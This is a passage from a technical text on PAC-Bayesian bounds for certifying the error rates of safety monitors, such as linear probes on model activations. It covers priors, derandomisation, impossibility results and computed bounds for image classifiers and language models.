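The weight on the divergence also affects how good the monitor is. Zhu, Ohannessian and Srebro (2026), in *Overfitting and Generalizing with (PAC) Bayesian Prediction in Noisy Binary Classification*, study a similar rule that uses the entropy of the training error instead of the error itself. With the weight that Bayes' rule implies, the predictor can overfit no matter how much data it has. If a posterior with 2% risk and small divergence exists, the rule still settles at a risk of 9.3% in the worst case. It reliably approaches 2% only if the weight on the divergence grows with the sample size, ideally in proportion to the square root of the sample size. A certificate for the overfitted posterior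 would still be valid, but it would have to reflect the higher risk.

### A linear probe, worked out in full

A linear probe is a small monitor that reads another model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes an input. It computes a weighted sum of them and flags the input if the sum is positive. Suppose engineers have 5,000 labelled examples, half of them unsafe, and scale every activation vector x to length 1. The label y is +1 for unsafe and −1 for safe. Training returns a weight vector w, also of length 1. The margin of an example is y·(w·x), which is positive when the probe is right and larger when the example lies further on the correct side of the decision boundary.

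Take the prior N(0, I) and the posterior N(μw, I), where the engineers choose the scale μ. Both distributions have the same width, so the second term of the Gaussian formula vanishes and

KL(Q‖P) = μ²/2,

whether the activations have 100 dimensions or 10,000.

Let u be a probe drawn from the posterior. Since x has length 1, the score y·(u·x) is normally distributed with mean μ times the margin and standard deviation 1. The probe errs when this score is negative, which has probability Φ(−μ × margin), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The Gibbs predictor's training error is the average of these probabilities over the examples. *PAC-Bayes Bounds with Data Dependent Priors* (Parrado-Hernández, Ambroladze and colleagues, 2012) uses the same construction for support vector machines, which are linear classifiers trained to have large margins, and credits it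 to Langford.

Suppose every example has a margin of exactly 0.2, and let μ = 10. The training error is Φ(−2), or 2.275%, and the divergence is 50 nats. With δ = 0.05, ln(2√n/δ) is 7.95, so the right-hand side of the kl form is 57.95/5,000 = 0.01159. The largest risk R that satisfies kl(0.02275‖R) ≤ 0.01159 is 5.3%. The table gives the results for other scales and for a margin of 0.02.

| μ | KL in nats | Training error, margin 0.2 | Certificate, margin 0.2 | Training error, margin 0.02 | Certificate, margin 0.02 |
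|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.5 | 15.9% | 19.4% | 46.0% | 50.5% |
| 10 | 50 | 2.3% | 5.3% | 42.1% | 49.7% |
| 15 | 112.5 | 0.1% | 2.9% | 38.2% | 49.1% |
| 31 | 480.5 | 0.0% | 9.3% | 26.8% | 48.4% |
| 60 | 1,800 | 0.0% | 30.3% | 11.5% | 51.6% |

At a margin of 0.2, the best certificate is 2.9%, at a scale of about 15. At a margin of 0.02, no scale brings it below 48.4%, hardly better than the 50% risk of a monitor that never flags anything. The probe w classifies all 5,000 examples correctly in both cases. With the small margin, its decisions depend on the exact direction of w, and a posterior precise enough to preserve them is too far from the prior to give a low bound. The small-margin probe may still be an excellent monitor, but we can't certify that with this prior and sample.

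To reduce the Gibbs predictor's training error to 2.3% at a margin of 0.02, the engineers need μ = 100 and a divergence of 5,000 nats. They would need 500,000 examples to keep the divergence per example at its earlier level. In general, the divergence per example at a given training error depends on the number of examples times the squared margin, which is 200 in the first case and 2 in the second without the extra examples.

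### What a prior may know

The prior N(0, I) treats all directions alike. A better prior would favour directions that separate safe from unsafe activations. The proof requires only that the prior P not depend on the sample the engineers draw, so P may depend on the distribution of cases, even if nobody knows that distribution.

Parrado-Hernández and colleagues centre the prior on a multiple η of the true mean of y·x, a vector that points from typical safe activations towards typical unsafe ones. The engineers can't compute the true mean, but with probability at least 1 − δ/2 their sample average lies within (2 + √(2 ln(2/δ)))/√n of it. For 5,000 examples this is 0.067. They can therefore bound the divergence from the unknown prior from above by adding 0.067η to the distance they measure. This step uses half of δ, but all 5,000 examples remain available for the bound.

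A pretrained model can also supply the prior. Zhang, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Complex Models under Unbounded Loss Using PAC-Bayes Bounds*, note that the prior's mean can be the initial model. When engineers fine-tune a language model into a monitor, the initial model encodes a great deal about text, and fine-tuning may move the weights only a little. Weights that stay frozen add nothing to the divergence. This prior is valid only if pretraining did not use the transcripts on which the engineers evaluate the bound. Evaluating the bound on a public test set that was in the pretraining data would violate this condition. For a probe, training the monitored model on the probe's 5,000 examples would also violate it, because the model's activations would then depend on the sample.

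### Priors trained on part of the data

If no suitable pretrained model exists, the engineers can train a prior themselves on examples that they then leave out of the bound. Amiran Ambroladze, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor introduced this idea in 2006. With n₂ examples left for the evaluation, the kl form, as given in *Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes* (2021), becomes

kl(r₂(Q)‖R(Q)) ≤ ( KL(Q‖P₁) + ln(2√n₂/δ) ) / n₂,

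where P₁ is the prior trained on the first part and r₂(Q) is the error on the second. Zhang and colleagues object that the split leaves less data for training the posterior. But Parrado-Hernández and colleagues point out that the engineers may still train it on all the examples. They concede that this looks like cheating at first. It is valid because the theorem allows any posterior, and only the prior must be independent of the second part.

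Suppose the engineers train a first probe w₁ on 2,500 of the examples with margin 0.02, and the final probe w is 0.1 away from it, an angle of about six degrees. With the prior N(100w₁, I) and the posterior N(100w, I), the training error is still 2.3%, but the divergence is ½·(100 × 0.1)² = 50 nats instead of 5,000. With the 2,500 remaining examples, the certificate is 7.0%, compared with 48.4% for the prior centred at zero.

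A larger first part brings the prior closer to the posterior but leaves fewer examples in the bound's denominator. If the squared distance between w₁ and w shrinks in inverse proportion to the size of the first part, using 500 examples for the prior gives a certificate of 11.2%, and using 4,500 gives 12.5%. An even split is close to optimal here. Each split has its own prior, so choosing among several again requires a union bound.

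Even the best data-independent prior cannot always match one chosen using part of the sample. *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds* (Dziugaite et al., 2020) shows this for bounds in which the divergence enters linearly. It compares the best prior that someone with full knowledge of the distribution could choose with the best prior that may also depend on part of the sample. In one case, the first gives a vacuous bound and the second a non-vacuous one. The training procedure in that case gives early training examples a large influence on the final weights, so the noise in those examples makes the posterior vary widely from sample to sample, and no single prior is close to all the possible posteriors. Once the early examples are fixed, the posterior varies much less, so a prior that depends on them can be closer to it.

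*Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2018) shows how to use the same sample to choose the prior and compute the bound. A randomised procedure is differentially private if changing one example changes the probability of any outcome only by a small factor. A prior chosen by such a procedure depends so weakly on each example that a slightly larger bound still holds. Zhang and colleagues object that the method is of limited use in practice because engineers must prove that their procedure is differentially private.

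The opposite problem arises when all the useful learning happens in the prior. García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025) leave data-dependent priors out of *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates for neural networks* for this reason. They argue that on harder tasks, such as the CIFAR-10 set of small photographs, the posterior hardly moves from the trained prior and performs no better. The procedure then amounts to training on one part of the data and testing on the other.

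### Recursive priors

An ordinary split discards some information. The bound depends on the number of examples in the second part but ignores how many examples shaped the prior, so a prior trained on a million cases gets no more credit than an equally close one trained on a hundred. Wu and colleagues address this in *Recursive PAC-Bayes* (2024) by rewriting the risk of the posterior. For a factor c between 0 and 1,

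R(Q) = [ R(Q) − c·R(P) ] + c·R(P).

The bracketed term is the posterior's loss minus a scaled-down version of the prior's loss, and the engineers bound it using the newest batch of examples. They bound R(P) in the same way, treating P as the posterior and an earlier distribution as its prior, and repeat this until they reach a prior that used no data. The examples used to learn P therefore contribute to the bound on R(P).

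Suppose that c is ½, that the prior's predictions are wrong on 4% of cases, and that the posterior's are wrong on half of those and nowhere else. The excess loss is then ½ on 2% of cases, −½ on another 2% and zero on the remaining 96%. Its average is zero and its variance is low, so a bound that takes variance into account can limit it tightly. Seldin stresses that the standard kl form would lose this advantage because it ignores the variance. Wu and colleagues use a version that splits the excess loss into yes-or-no parts and applies the kl inequality to each.

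### From the Gibbs predictor to the deployed monitor

All the certificates above apply to a Gibbs predictor, but a company would normally deploy the single probe w. For a linear probe, the drawn scores u·x are symmetric around μ(w·x), so more than half of the drawn probes agree with w on any case that is not on its boundary. The deployed probe is therefore the majority vote of the posterior. Whenever the vote is wrong, at least half of the drawn probes are wrong, so the risk of the vote is at most 2R(Q). The 2.9% certificate becomes 5.8% for the deployed probe, and the 48.4% certificate for the small margin becomes 96.8%, which is useless.

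The factor of 2 loosens the bound if the deployed probe makes some training errors, because it doubles those as well. A margin argument reduces the factor by counting a drawn probe as wrong whenever its score y·(u·x) is below a threshold θ fixed in advance. If w errs on a case, the drawn probes' scores on that case are centred at zero or lower, so a drawn score is below θ with probability at least Φ(θ). The risk of w is then at most 1/Φ(θ) times the Gibbs risk under this stricter count, which the theorem bounds as before. Setting θ = 0 gives the original factor of 2.

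The table gives the deployed probe's best certificates over all scales μ. In the third column, every margin is 0.2. In the last column, the probe misclassifies a fifth of the examples, each with a margin of −0.2.

| θ | Factor 1/Φ(θ) | No training errors | 20% training errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 5.8% | 56% |
| 1 | 1.19 | 5.5% | 38% |
| 2 | 1.02 | 6.9% | 36% |

A higher threshold requires a larger μ, which increases the divergence. This is worthwhile when there are many errors to double, but not when there are almost none. Biggs and Guedj (2021), in *On Margins and Derandomisation in PAC-Bayes*, develop bounds of this kind for several classes of predictor. Their bound for linear predictors without margin violations matches a known lower bound, so a better proof could improve it only slightly.

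Neural networks lack the symmetry of the linear probe, so the network with the posterior's mean weights may not agree with the majority vote. Linking the two takes a separate argument about how much noise in the weights can change the outputs. García-Pérez and colleagues report a handwritten-digit network whose Gibbs predictor erred on 16.3% of the test cases and whose mean-weight version erred on 9.6%. The certificate of 33.5% applied only to the Gibbs predictor.

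Disintegrated bounds, such as the earlier one for a single draw, certify one predictor h that the engineers draw from the posterior and keep. For the linear probe, the log ratio ln(Q(h)/P(h)) in that bound varies from draw to draw, with mean μ²/2 and standard deviation μ. At μ = 15, a typical draw has a log ratio of 112.5 nats and about the same certificate as the Gibbs predictor, 2.9%. A draw two standard deviations above the mean has a log ratio of 142.5 nats and a certificate of 3.5% at the same training error.

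Viallard, Germain and colleagues (2021) found that this variation makes the bound hard to minimise during training. They replace the log ratio with the Rényi divergence, a relative of the KL divergence that does not depend on the draw but is usually larger. In the version they use to illustrate this increase, the Rényi divergence for the probe is μ², twice the KL divergence. The certificate rises to 5.3%. The switch also adds ln(8/δ²), about 8 nats, which has little effect with 5,000 examples.

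In both versions, the guarantee no longer holds for all posteriors simultaneously. The engineers must commit to a training procedure beforehand, and if they keep the best of ten draws, they need a union bound over the ten.

### Priors that are codes

A discrete prior can certify a single monitor directly. If the prior P gives a monitor h positive probability, a posterior with all its weight on h has a divergence from P of ln(1/P(h)), which is the term in the weighted union bound. It is hard to give useful monitors a reasonable probability because there are so many possible monitors.

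Codes solve this. Suppose that the engineers fix a decoder in advance, a program that turns strings of bits into monitors, and that no valid string is the beginning of another. If L(h) is the length of the string for h, the numbers 2^(−L(h)) add up to at most 1 and so can serve as prior weights. The divergence is then

ln(1/P(h)) = L(h)·ln 2 ≈ 0.69·L(h) nats.

A short description plays the same role as a short distance from a Gaussian prior. Zhu and colleagues present their PAC-Bayesian rule as the continuous counterpart of choosing a predictor by description length. The decoder may contain a whole pretrained model without adding to the description's length, as long as that model was built without using the sample. The description then only has to specify what the engineers changed, or the written instruction they gave to a frozen language model.

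A list of forbidden phrases with 40 characters at 8 bits each takes 320 bits, or 222 nats. If the list errs on 2% of the 10,000 training transcripts, the bound on its error rate is 6.5%. This bound applies directly to the list, so it needs neither doubling nor a random draw. A one-kilobyte monitor takes 5,678 nats, which raises the bound to 49% at the same training error. A code must specify the deployed weights exactly, including digits that don't affect the predictions. Each 8-bit weight therefore adds 5.5 nats, three times as much as under a Gaussian posterior one-tenth as wide as its prior.

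## Proofs that some bounds cannot be small

A prior can greatly lower a certificate, but only if it suits the problem. For some learning problems, theorists have proved that no choice of prior or complexity measure gives a small bound in every case. These results differ in what they allow the bound to depend on, which affects how much they matter for a given monitor.

### An alarm cut-off that no prior fits

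Many monitors compute a score and flag every case whose score exceeds a cut-off. Learning the cut-off from labelled scores is one of the easiest problems in learning theory. If some cut-off separates safe from unsafe cases perfectly, fewer than 50 examples are enough to ensure, with probability 99%, that any cut-off that fits them has a risk below 25%. Livni and Moran (2020) prove in *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework* that PAC-Bayesian bounds nevertheless cannot guarantee this if a score can be any whole number.

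For any learner that turns n labelled scores into a posterior Q, and any level K, however large, there is a distribution of scores, labelled without error by some cut-off, with the following property. For every prior P fixed before the sample is drawn, even one that depends on the distribution, the probability that KL(Q‖P) > K or R(Q) > 1/4 is at least 1/16. The certificate may still be small on samples where neither inequality holds.

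Suppose scores run from 1 to N, all equally likely, and the true cut-off is N/2. A simple learner puts its cut-off at the highest safe score in a sample of n, which typically lies about N/n below the true cut-off and changes from sample to sample. The prior has to spread its weight over all these plausible values, so the divergence averages at least about ln(N/n), which grows without limit as N grows. The learner could keep the divergence small by rounding its cut-off to a coarse grid fixed in advance. But if all the scores fall between two neighbouring grid points, half of them safe and half unsafe, every cut-off on the grid has a risk of 50%.

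To cover every learner, Livni and Moran use Ramsey theory, the study of patterns that must appear in any sufficiently large structure. They show that for any learner, there is a large set of scores on which its output depends almost entirely on the scores' order and labels, not their values. The hard distribution is uniform on this set, with the true cut-off in the middle. A learner that does much better than chance must rarely flag low scores and usually flag high ones, so its probability of flagging must jump at some sample point. Moving that point between its neighbours moves the jump. Anyone who draws enough predictors from the posterior can find the jump by binary search, so posteriors with different jumps are easy to tell apart, and no single prior can be close to most of them.

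The VC dimension does not measure this difficulty. *New Lower Bounds for Private PAC Learning* (2026) shows that cut-offs on N points have a VC dimension of 1 for every N, while their Littlestone dimension is log₂(N + 1), rounded down. The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes an adversary who picks cases one at a time can force on a learner. *The Bayesian Stability Zoo* (2023) extends Livni and Moran's result from cut-offs to every class of predictors with infinite Littlestone dimension.

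According to NeurIPS's meta-review of *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework* (2020), reviewers objected that the paper analysed a fairly loose bound and a problem of little practical interest. Livni and Moran replied that Seeger's tighter bound can fail too, and that their result holds for any class that contains one-dimensional classifiers, such as the class of linear classifiers on many features.

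### Ways around the threshold result

In the proof, the distribution is chosen after the learner. But if the engineers already know how scores are distributed, even without labels, they can space about 100 candidate cut-offs so that 1% of cases fall between each cut-off and the next. A learner restricted to these candidates has a divergence from a uniform prior over them of at most ln 100, or 4.6 nats, whatever the size of N.

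A data-dependent prior gives a similar result without that knowledge. The engineers can set aside 5,000 of their 10,000 transcripts and use their scores as candidate cut-offs, which makes the KL term 8.5 nats. They then choose a cut-off with the other 5,000. If the chosen cut-off makes one error on those 5,000, the kl form gives a certificate of 0.4%. Livni and Moran's theorem does not apply, because this prior depends on part of the sample.

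Finite precision also helps. A 64-bit score allows 2^64 cut-offs, and under a uniform prior the KL divergence for any single cut-off is 44 nats. With no errors on 10,000 transcripts, the certified error rate is at most 0.53%. The theorem does not rule out small bounds at this scale. For two examples and the constants that give the 1/4 above, it guarantees a regular set of size log₂ log₂ N divided by 80⁶. For N = 2^64 this is 6 divided by 262 billion, which is less than one point. Livni and Moran call the weak dependence on N perhaps the biggest caveat of their result. The number of examples that a useful bound requires must grow with N, but they prove only that it grows at least as fast as the number of times one must take the logarithm of N to reach 1 or less, which is 5 for N = 2^64.

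Finite precision helps much less for a large network, as the earlier count for a million 16-bit weights showed. Whether a small bound exists then depends on how training sets the weights.

### Good classifiers with large uniform bounds

A uniform-convergence bound limits the gap between risk and empirical risk for all predictors in a set at once, as the union bound does for a list. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, construct cases where the bound stays close to 1 even when the set contains only the networks that training returns, which many hoped would make the bound small.

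Their simplest case is a linear classifier. Each input has a few signal features, which reveal the label y (+1 or −1), and D features of Gaussian noise. The noise vector's squared length is 32 on average. Training starts with all weights at zero and takes one gradient step for each of n examples. The learned weights consist of a correct signal part and a noise part, which is the sum of the training examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label.

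On a new case, the signal part contributes 4 to the score y·(w·x). The noise part contributes a random amount with mean zero and standard deviation 32√(n/D). When D = 1,000n, this standard deviation is about 1, so the classifier errs on about 4 new cases in 100,000. On a training example, the score is about 36, because the weights contain a copy of that example's noise vector, which adds another 32.

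Flipping the sign of every noise vector in the training sample, while leaving the signals and labels alone, changes the scores to about 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier gets every example wrong. The altered sample is as likely as the original because Gaussian noise is symmetric. A uniform bound may fail on a fraction δ of samples, but these must be the same samples for every classifier. For δ up to 1/4, the bound must therefore hold on both some original sample and its altered version. The classifier trained on that original has almost zero risk but an empirical risk of 1 on the altered version, so the bound must be almost 1.

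Nagarajan and Kolter found the same behaviour in a trained network with 100,000 hidden units that separated two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions. The test error fell as they raised the sample size from about 4,000 to 65,000. But when they moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network misclassified every moved point.

They also trained five-layer networks on MNIST with a batch size of 1. As the sample size n increased, the test error fell, but two published bounds grew because the weights moved further from their initial values. This distance grew at least as fast as n^0.4. For a Gaussian prior of fixed width centred on the initial weights, the distance term in the divergence therefore grew at least as fast as n^0.8, so ten times as much data would reduce that term per example by at most 37%. The published bounds behaved better with larger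 batches.

The proof covers two standard ways of transferring the PAC-Bayesian theorem from a Gibbs predictor to a single deployed network, but not the theorem for the Gibbs predictor itself. One way adds the change in loss caused by noise in the weights, and the other uses margins. In the linear example, the first kind of bound cannot fall below about 0.22 and the second stays near 1. Nagarajan and Kolter suspect, but do not prove, that every such transfer has this weakness. Their lower limits apply to the largest value of the bound over almost all samples, including cases where the classifier comes from one sample and the errors are measured on another. These limits do not determine the certificate for one classifier on its own training sample.

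The Gibbs certificate can be large even in cases the proof does not cover. With inputs scaled to length 1, the training margins in the linear example are about 1.06/√n. For 10,000 examples and the linear probe's prior N(0, I), the certificate is at least 51% for every scale μ. With no errors on 10,000 fresh cases, a held-out bound would again be 0.03%.

### Bounds that ignore the learner or the distribution

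In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested more than 40 other complexity measures on over 10,000 convolutional networks, and some failed surprisingly badly. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) asked whether a better measure could work in every setting. They call a bound uniformly tight if it is close to the true risk for every combination of learning algorithm and distribution.

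Their first result concerns bounds computed only from the training sample and the returned predictor. If the class of predictors has VC dimension d and the sample has at most d/2 examples, any such estimate of the risk can be off by about 1/8 or more for at least 49% of the combinations of algorithm and distribution that they consider.

Seldin's birthday example shows where 1/8 comes from. A predictor fits n of 2n students perfectly. Its risk is 0 if it has found a true rule, and about 1/4 if its answers are unrelated to the remaining birthdays. The sample and the predictor are the same in both cases, so a formula that uses only those must give the same number. The estimate with the smallest worst-case error is about 1/8, which is off by about 1/8 either way. A valid upper bound must be at least about 1/4, so it is too high by at least that much when the rule is true.

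A formula that also takes the learning algorithm into account can give a tighter bound. If the algorithm ignores the data and always returns the same predictor, the training error is an excellent estimate of the risk. But Gastpar and colleagues prove that algorithms which learn certain rich problems well cannot have a bound that is tight for all distributions. One such problem is parity, where the label is whether the number of ones among some chosen bits is odd. Two different parity rules disagree on exactly half of all inputs. If both rules fit a small sample and the algorithm returns one of them, its risk is either 0 or 1/2, so even the best estimate can be off by 1/4. For a similar problem with 11 labels, the estimate can be off by 0.45.

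It is disputed whether PAC-Bayesian bounds belong to the first group. Gastpar and colleagues argue that bounds based on flatness belong there when applied to large networks, but accept that others may reasonably disagree. If the engineers use one standard prior for every problem and derive the posterior from the trained weights, the bound depends only on the sample and the predictor, so the first result applies. A prior chosen for a particular task adds an assumption about the distribution. Gastpar and colleagues recommend developing bounds for specific combinations of algorithms and distributions, for which their results do not rule out tight bounds.

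### What the prior must already contain

Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is PAC-Bayes at Explaining Generalisation?*, work out how good such a prior has to be. They prove that for most PAC-Bayesian bounds, including the kl form, the lowest certificate over all posteriors depends only on the distribution of training error among predictors drawn from the prior. The number of weights and the structure of the network matter only through their effect on this distribution. The prior's average error is a poor guide to the lowest certificate. With 500 examples, a prior split evenly between a perfect predictor and one that errs half the time has an average error of 25% but leads to a certificate of 6.2%, while a prior with all its weight on a predictor with 10% error leads to 15.5%.

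They derive an explicit condition for an older bound by Catoni. With the best value of its free parameter, this bound equals r(Q) + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ). To certify a risk of G, even with no training errors, the divergence can be at most 2nG² − ln(1/δ). Since a posterior confined to a set of predictors with prior probability q has a divergence of at least ln(1/q), the prior must give good predictors a probability of roughly

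exp(−2nG²)/δ

or more. For a certificate of 1.5% on the 60,000 MNIST training images with δ = 0.035, their numerical evaluation requires a probability of at least 5.3 × 10⁻¹¹ on predictors with less than 1% training error.

To show that this is demanding, Picard-Weibel and colleagues imagine a prior that sorts the digits into 20 correct groups but labels each group at random. It gives predictors with at most 1.65% error a total probability of about 2 × 10⁻²⁰. However, whether this prior fails depends on the bound. The perfect labelling has a prior probability of 10⁻²⁰, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 46 nats. The older bound gives this labelling a certificate of 2.0%, while the kl form gives 0.09%. Picard-Weibel and colleagues acknowledge that tighter bounds would require less of the prior. But no choice of bound would help a prior that guesses the label of every image independently.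 Its kl-form certificate can never fall below 90%, the error rate of guessing among ten digits.

Zhu and colleagues also prove a positive result for their learning rule. If some posterior with risk below one half lies within a divergence D of the prior, a suitable weight on the divergence brings the rule's expected risk to within √(D/n) of that posterior's risk, up to constants and logarithms. This holds for any distribution and any size of domain. For cut-offs on an unlimited number line, however, D has no upper limit, because some distributions put every good cut-off where the prior has almost no probability.

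Picard-Weibel and colleagues conclude that PAC-Bayesian bounds for deep networks often confirm good generalisation without explaining it. If a network trained on half the data serves as the prior, it must already generalise well for the bound to be small, and the theorem does not explain why it does. They take a similar view of priors that favour compressible networks, and attribute the small bounds to the idea that compressible networks generalise.

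### One monitor and one sample

An explanation of generalisation should predict which networks will do well on new data and ideally help engineers design better ones, whereas a certificate only has to bound the risk of one monitor. Gastpar and colleagues draw this contrast when they exclude validation data from their question, because testing on such data measures performance after the fact but gives little insight into its causes. Conversely, *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) points out that a quantity that predicts the generalisation error accurately need not be useful in a bound.

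These proofs do not invalidate the PAC-Bayesian theorem or show that the company with 10,000 transcripts must get a large certificate for its monitor. Livni and Moran choose a distribution to defeat a given learner, and Gastpar and colleagues consider many combinations of algorithm and distribution, whereas the company has one algorithm and one distribution. If its engineers meet the theorem's conditions and obtain a certificate of 3.9%, the usual guarantee applies, and the company does not need to explain why the monitor generalises. Since risk cannot be negative, this certificate overstates the true risk by at most 3.9 percentage points.

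A prior that works for one monitor may not work for the next. A large certificate is also only weak evidence against a monitor, since the linear classifier with a certificate of 51% errs on only about 4 cases in 100,000.

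## Bounds computed for neural networks and language models

The impossibility results do not determine how large a certificate is for a particular network trained on a particular data set, so researchers have to compute it. In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy computed what they believed were the first non-vacuous bounds for networks with many more weights than training examples. Researchers have since computed certificates for much larger image classifiers and for language models with up to 70 billion weights.

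### Image classifiers

Langford and Caruana had earlier computed bounds for networks with two hidden units. They trained a network, measured how far each weight could move before the training error rose by about one percentage point, and used those distances to set the widths of a Gaussian posterior. This doesn't work for a large network, where most individual weights have almost no effect on the error. Dziugaite and Roy instead minimised the bound itself, using gradient descent to adjust the centre and width of every weight's distribution. Their prior was a Gaussian around the random initial weights, with a width chosen from a grid fixed in advance.

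The task was to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9 in MNIST, with 55,000 training images. A network with 471,000 weights, trained in the usual way, misclassified 1.8% of the test images. The Gibbs predictor built around it misclassified 3.4%, and its certificate was 16.1%, valid with probability 96.5%. Across six networks with up to 2.4 million weights, the certificates ranged from 16.1% to 22.3%, while bounds from held-out images were around 3%.

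The divergence in the 16.1% bound was 5,144 nats, or about 0.011 nats per weight, whereas storing one bit per weight would take 0.69 nats. The posterior therefore specified almost all the weights very imprecisely. When Dziugaite and Roy trained a network of the same shape on random labels, the divergence rose to 201,131 nats and the bound became vacuous. The best known upper limit on the VC dimension was 26 million in both cases, so a VC bound could not have distinguished the network trained on real labels from the one that had memorised random labels.

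Dziugaite and Roy suspected that their certificates were larger than necessary, because a network has many equivalent sets of weights and their calculation used only one. The rescaling method of Rouchouse and colleagues partly addresses this problem and also produces numerical bounds. In their experiments, it typically cut the divergence to a quarter of its original value. The same reduction here would lower the 16.1% to about 8%.

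Later work reduced the divergence much further by changing the prior. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2021) trained Gaussian posteriors to minimise a bound, and Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, used their code with priors trained on part of the data. Another approach is to compress the network. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 method by Lotfi and others that sets every weight to its initial value plus a fixed random combination of a small number of trainable values. After training, the method rounds those values to a few levels and stores them with arithmetic coding, which uses fewer bits for common levels.

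Bazinet and colleagues applied both approaches to convolutional networks. The table sets their results beside the 2017 result, with code lengths converted to nats.

| Task and method | Starting point | Complexity in nats | Test error | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups of digits, Gaussian posterior (2017) | Random weights | 5,144 | 3.4% | 16.1% |
| Ten digits, Gaussian posterior | Network trained on 20% of the data | 4.7 | 0.8% | 2.3% |
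| Ten digits, compressed update | Network trained on 20% of the data | about 220 | 0.9% | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10, Gaussian posterior | Network trained on 60% or 70% of the data | 1.6 | 11.3% | 14.0% |
| CIFAR-10, compressed update | Network trained on 50% of the data | about 170 | 15.0% | 20.2% |

The networks and tasks differ, so not all of the drop from 16.1% to 2.3% is due to the prior. But the divergence fell by a factor of about 1,100, far more than any change of architecture achieved in the 2017 experiments. A divergence under 5 nats means the posterior has hardly moved from the prior, which was García-Pérez and colleagues' objection to trained priors. The compressed CIFAR-10 networks support this objection. Even after an extensive search over settings, the best bounds came from updates so small that the network hardly improved after pretraining, if at all.

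### Language models, with documents as cases

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its usual loss is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the token that came next. This loss has no maximum, since the probability can be arbitrarily close to zero. The tokens within a text are also not independent, so Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues treated whole documents as the independent cases and averaged the loss over the tokens in each.

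The researchers capped the loss by mixing the model's predictions with uniform guessing. With weight α on guessing and a vocabulary of V tokens, every token has a probability of at least α/V, so the loss can't exceed log₂(V/α). For GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and α = 0.1, the maximum is 18.9 bits, and the mixing adds at most 0.15 bits to the loss on any token. A smaller α distorts the predictions less but raises the maximum, to 28.9 bits at α = 0.0001. They chose α from a short list after training and added the choice to the description length.

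They then trained models with the GPT-2 architecture on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages with about 9 billion tokens. The smallest model had 124 million weights. Their compression method, SubLoRA, builds on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which represents the change to each large weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices. SubLoRA generates the entries of those thin matrices from a single vector of 5,000 to 200,000 trainable numbers, which it stores in rounded form.

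| Model with 124 million weights | Loss on validation texts | Bound on loss |
|---|---|---|
| SubLoRA | 10.53 bits | 12.12 bits |
| LoRA only | 11.21 bits | 13.09 bits |
| Random subspace only | 13.85 bits | 14.59 bits |
| Ordinary training | 4.35 bits | 70.76 bits |
| Uniform guessing | – | 15.62 bits |

The SubLoRA bound of 12.12 bits corresponds to choosing among about 4,500 equally likely tokens, so it rules out uniform guessing among 50,000. The ordinary model's validation loss corresponds to choosing among about 20, but its bound is vacuous. The compressed model often produced ungrammatical text, and its error rate for picking exactly the right token was certified to be at most 96.41%.

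To check whether the bounds reflected structure in language, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues also trained models on texts with the tokens in random order. The bounds got worse, and the one for picking the right token became vacuous. Their claim that larger models get better bounds is less well supported. For models with 354 to 849 million weights, the bounds on the loss were between 11.95 and 12.10 bits, only slightly below 12.12, although they had tried fewer settings for these models. The smallest model had the best bound for whether the right token is among the model's top 100 guesses.

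### Counting tokens instead of documents

In these bounds, a document of a thousand tokens counts as one case. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) showed how to count each token as a case without assuming that tokens are independent.

Suppose a model reads a text and incurs a loss on token i. Compare this with the average loss it would incur if someone drew token i again from the true distribution, given the same preceding text. The difference has mean zero whatever the preceding text was. A running sum of such differences is a martingale, which means that its expected next value is its current value. Azuma's inequality gives martingales the same kind of exponential limit that Hoeffding's inequality gives sums of independent terms. For m tokens, a loss range of Δ and a model h with prior weight P(h), it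 follows with probability at least 1 − δ that

average redrawn loss ≤ average observed loss + Δ·√( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m ).

Treating each token as a case allows much longer descriptions. LLaMA 2, a family of language models from Meta, has a version with 70 billion weights. At 2 bits per weight, these take 140 billion bits, or 97 billion nats. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues evaluated their bounds on Amber, a data set of 1.2 trillion tokens. With a loss range of 18 bits, the margin is about 3.6 bits, compared with a loss of 15 bits for uniform guessing over the model's vocabulary. If each case were a document of 1,000 tokens, the margin would be about 114 bits. The smaller margin let the researchers use publicly available rounded versions of LLaMA 2, without retraining, and obtain the first non-vacuous bounds for deployed language models.

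However, the new bound limits a different quantity, which averages over the contexts in the data set and redraws only the next token, so the bound does not cover new contexts. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues argue that this quantity is still meaningful because many contexts allow a wide range of next tokens. They estimated it for GPT-2 models of different sizes by drawing the tokens from a LLaMA 2 model, and the estimates had a correlation of 97.9% with accuracy on other tasks. This is evidence from only a few models, and it does not prove anything about new texts.

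Next-token loss also differs from a monitor's risk. The chat versions of LLaMA had looser bounds than the base versions because dialogue training made them worse at predicting ordinary text, but a chat version may well be the better choice for judging a conversation. Counting tokens also doesn't help a monitor that gives one verdict per transcript, because 10,000 labelled transcripts provide only 10,000 verdicts to check, however long the transcripts are.

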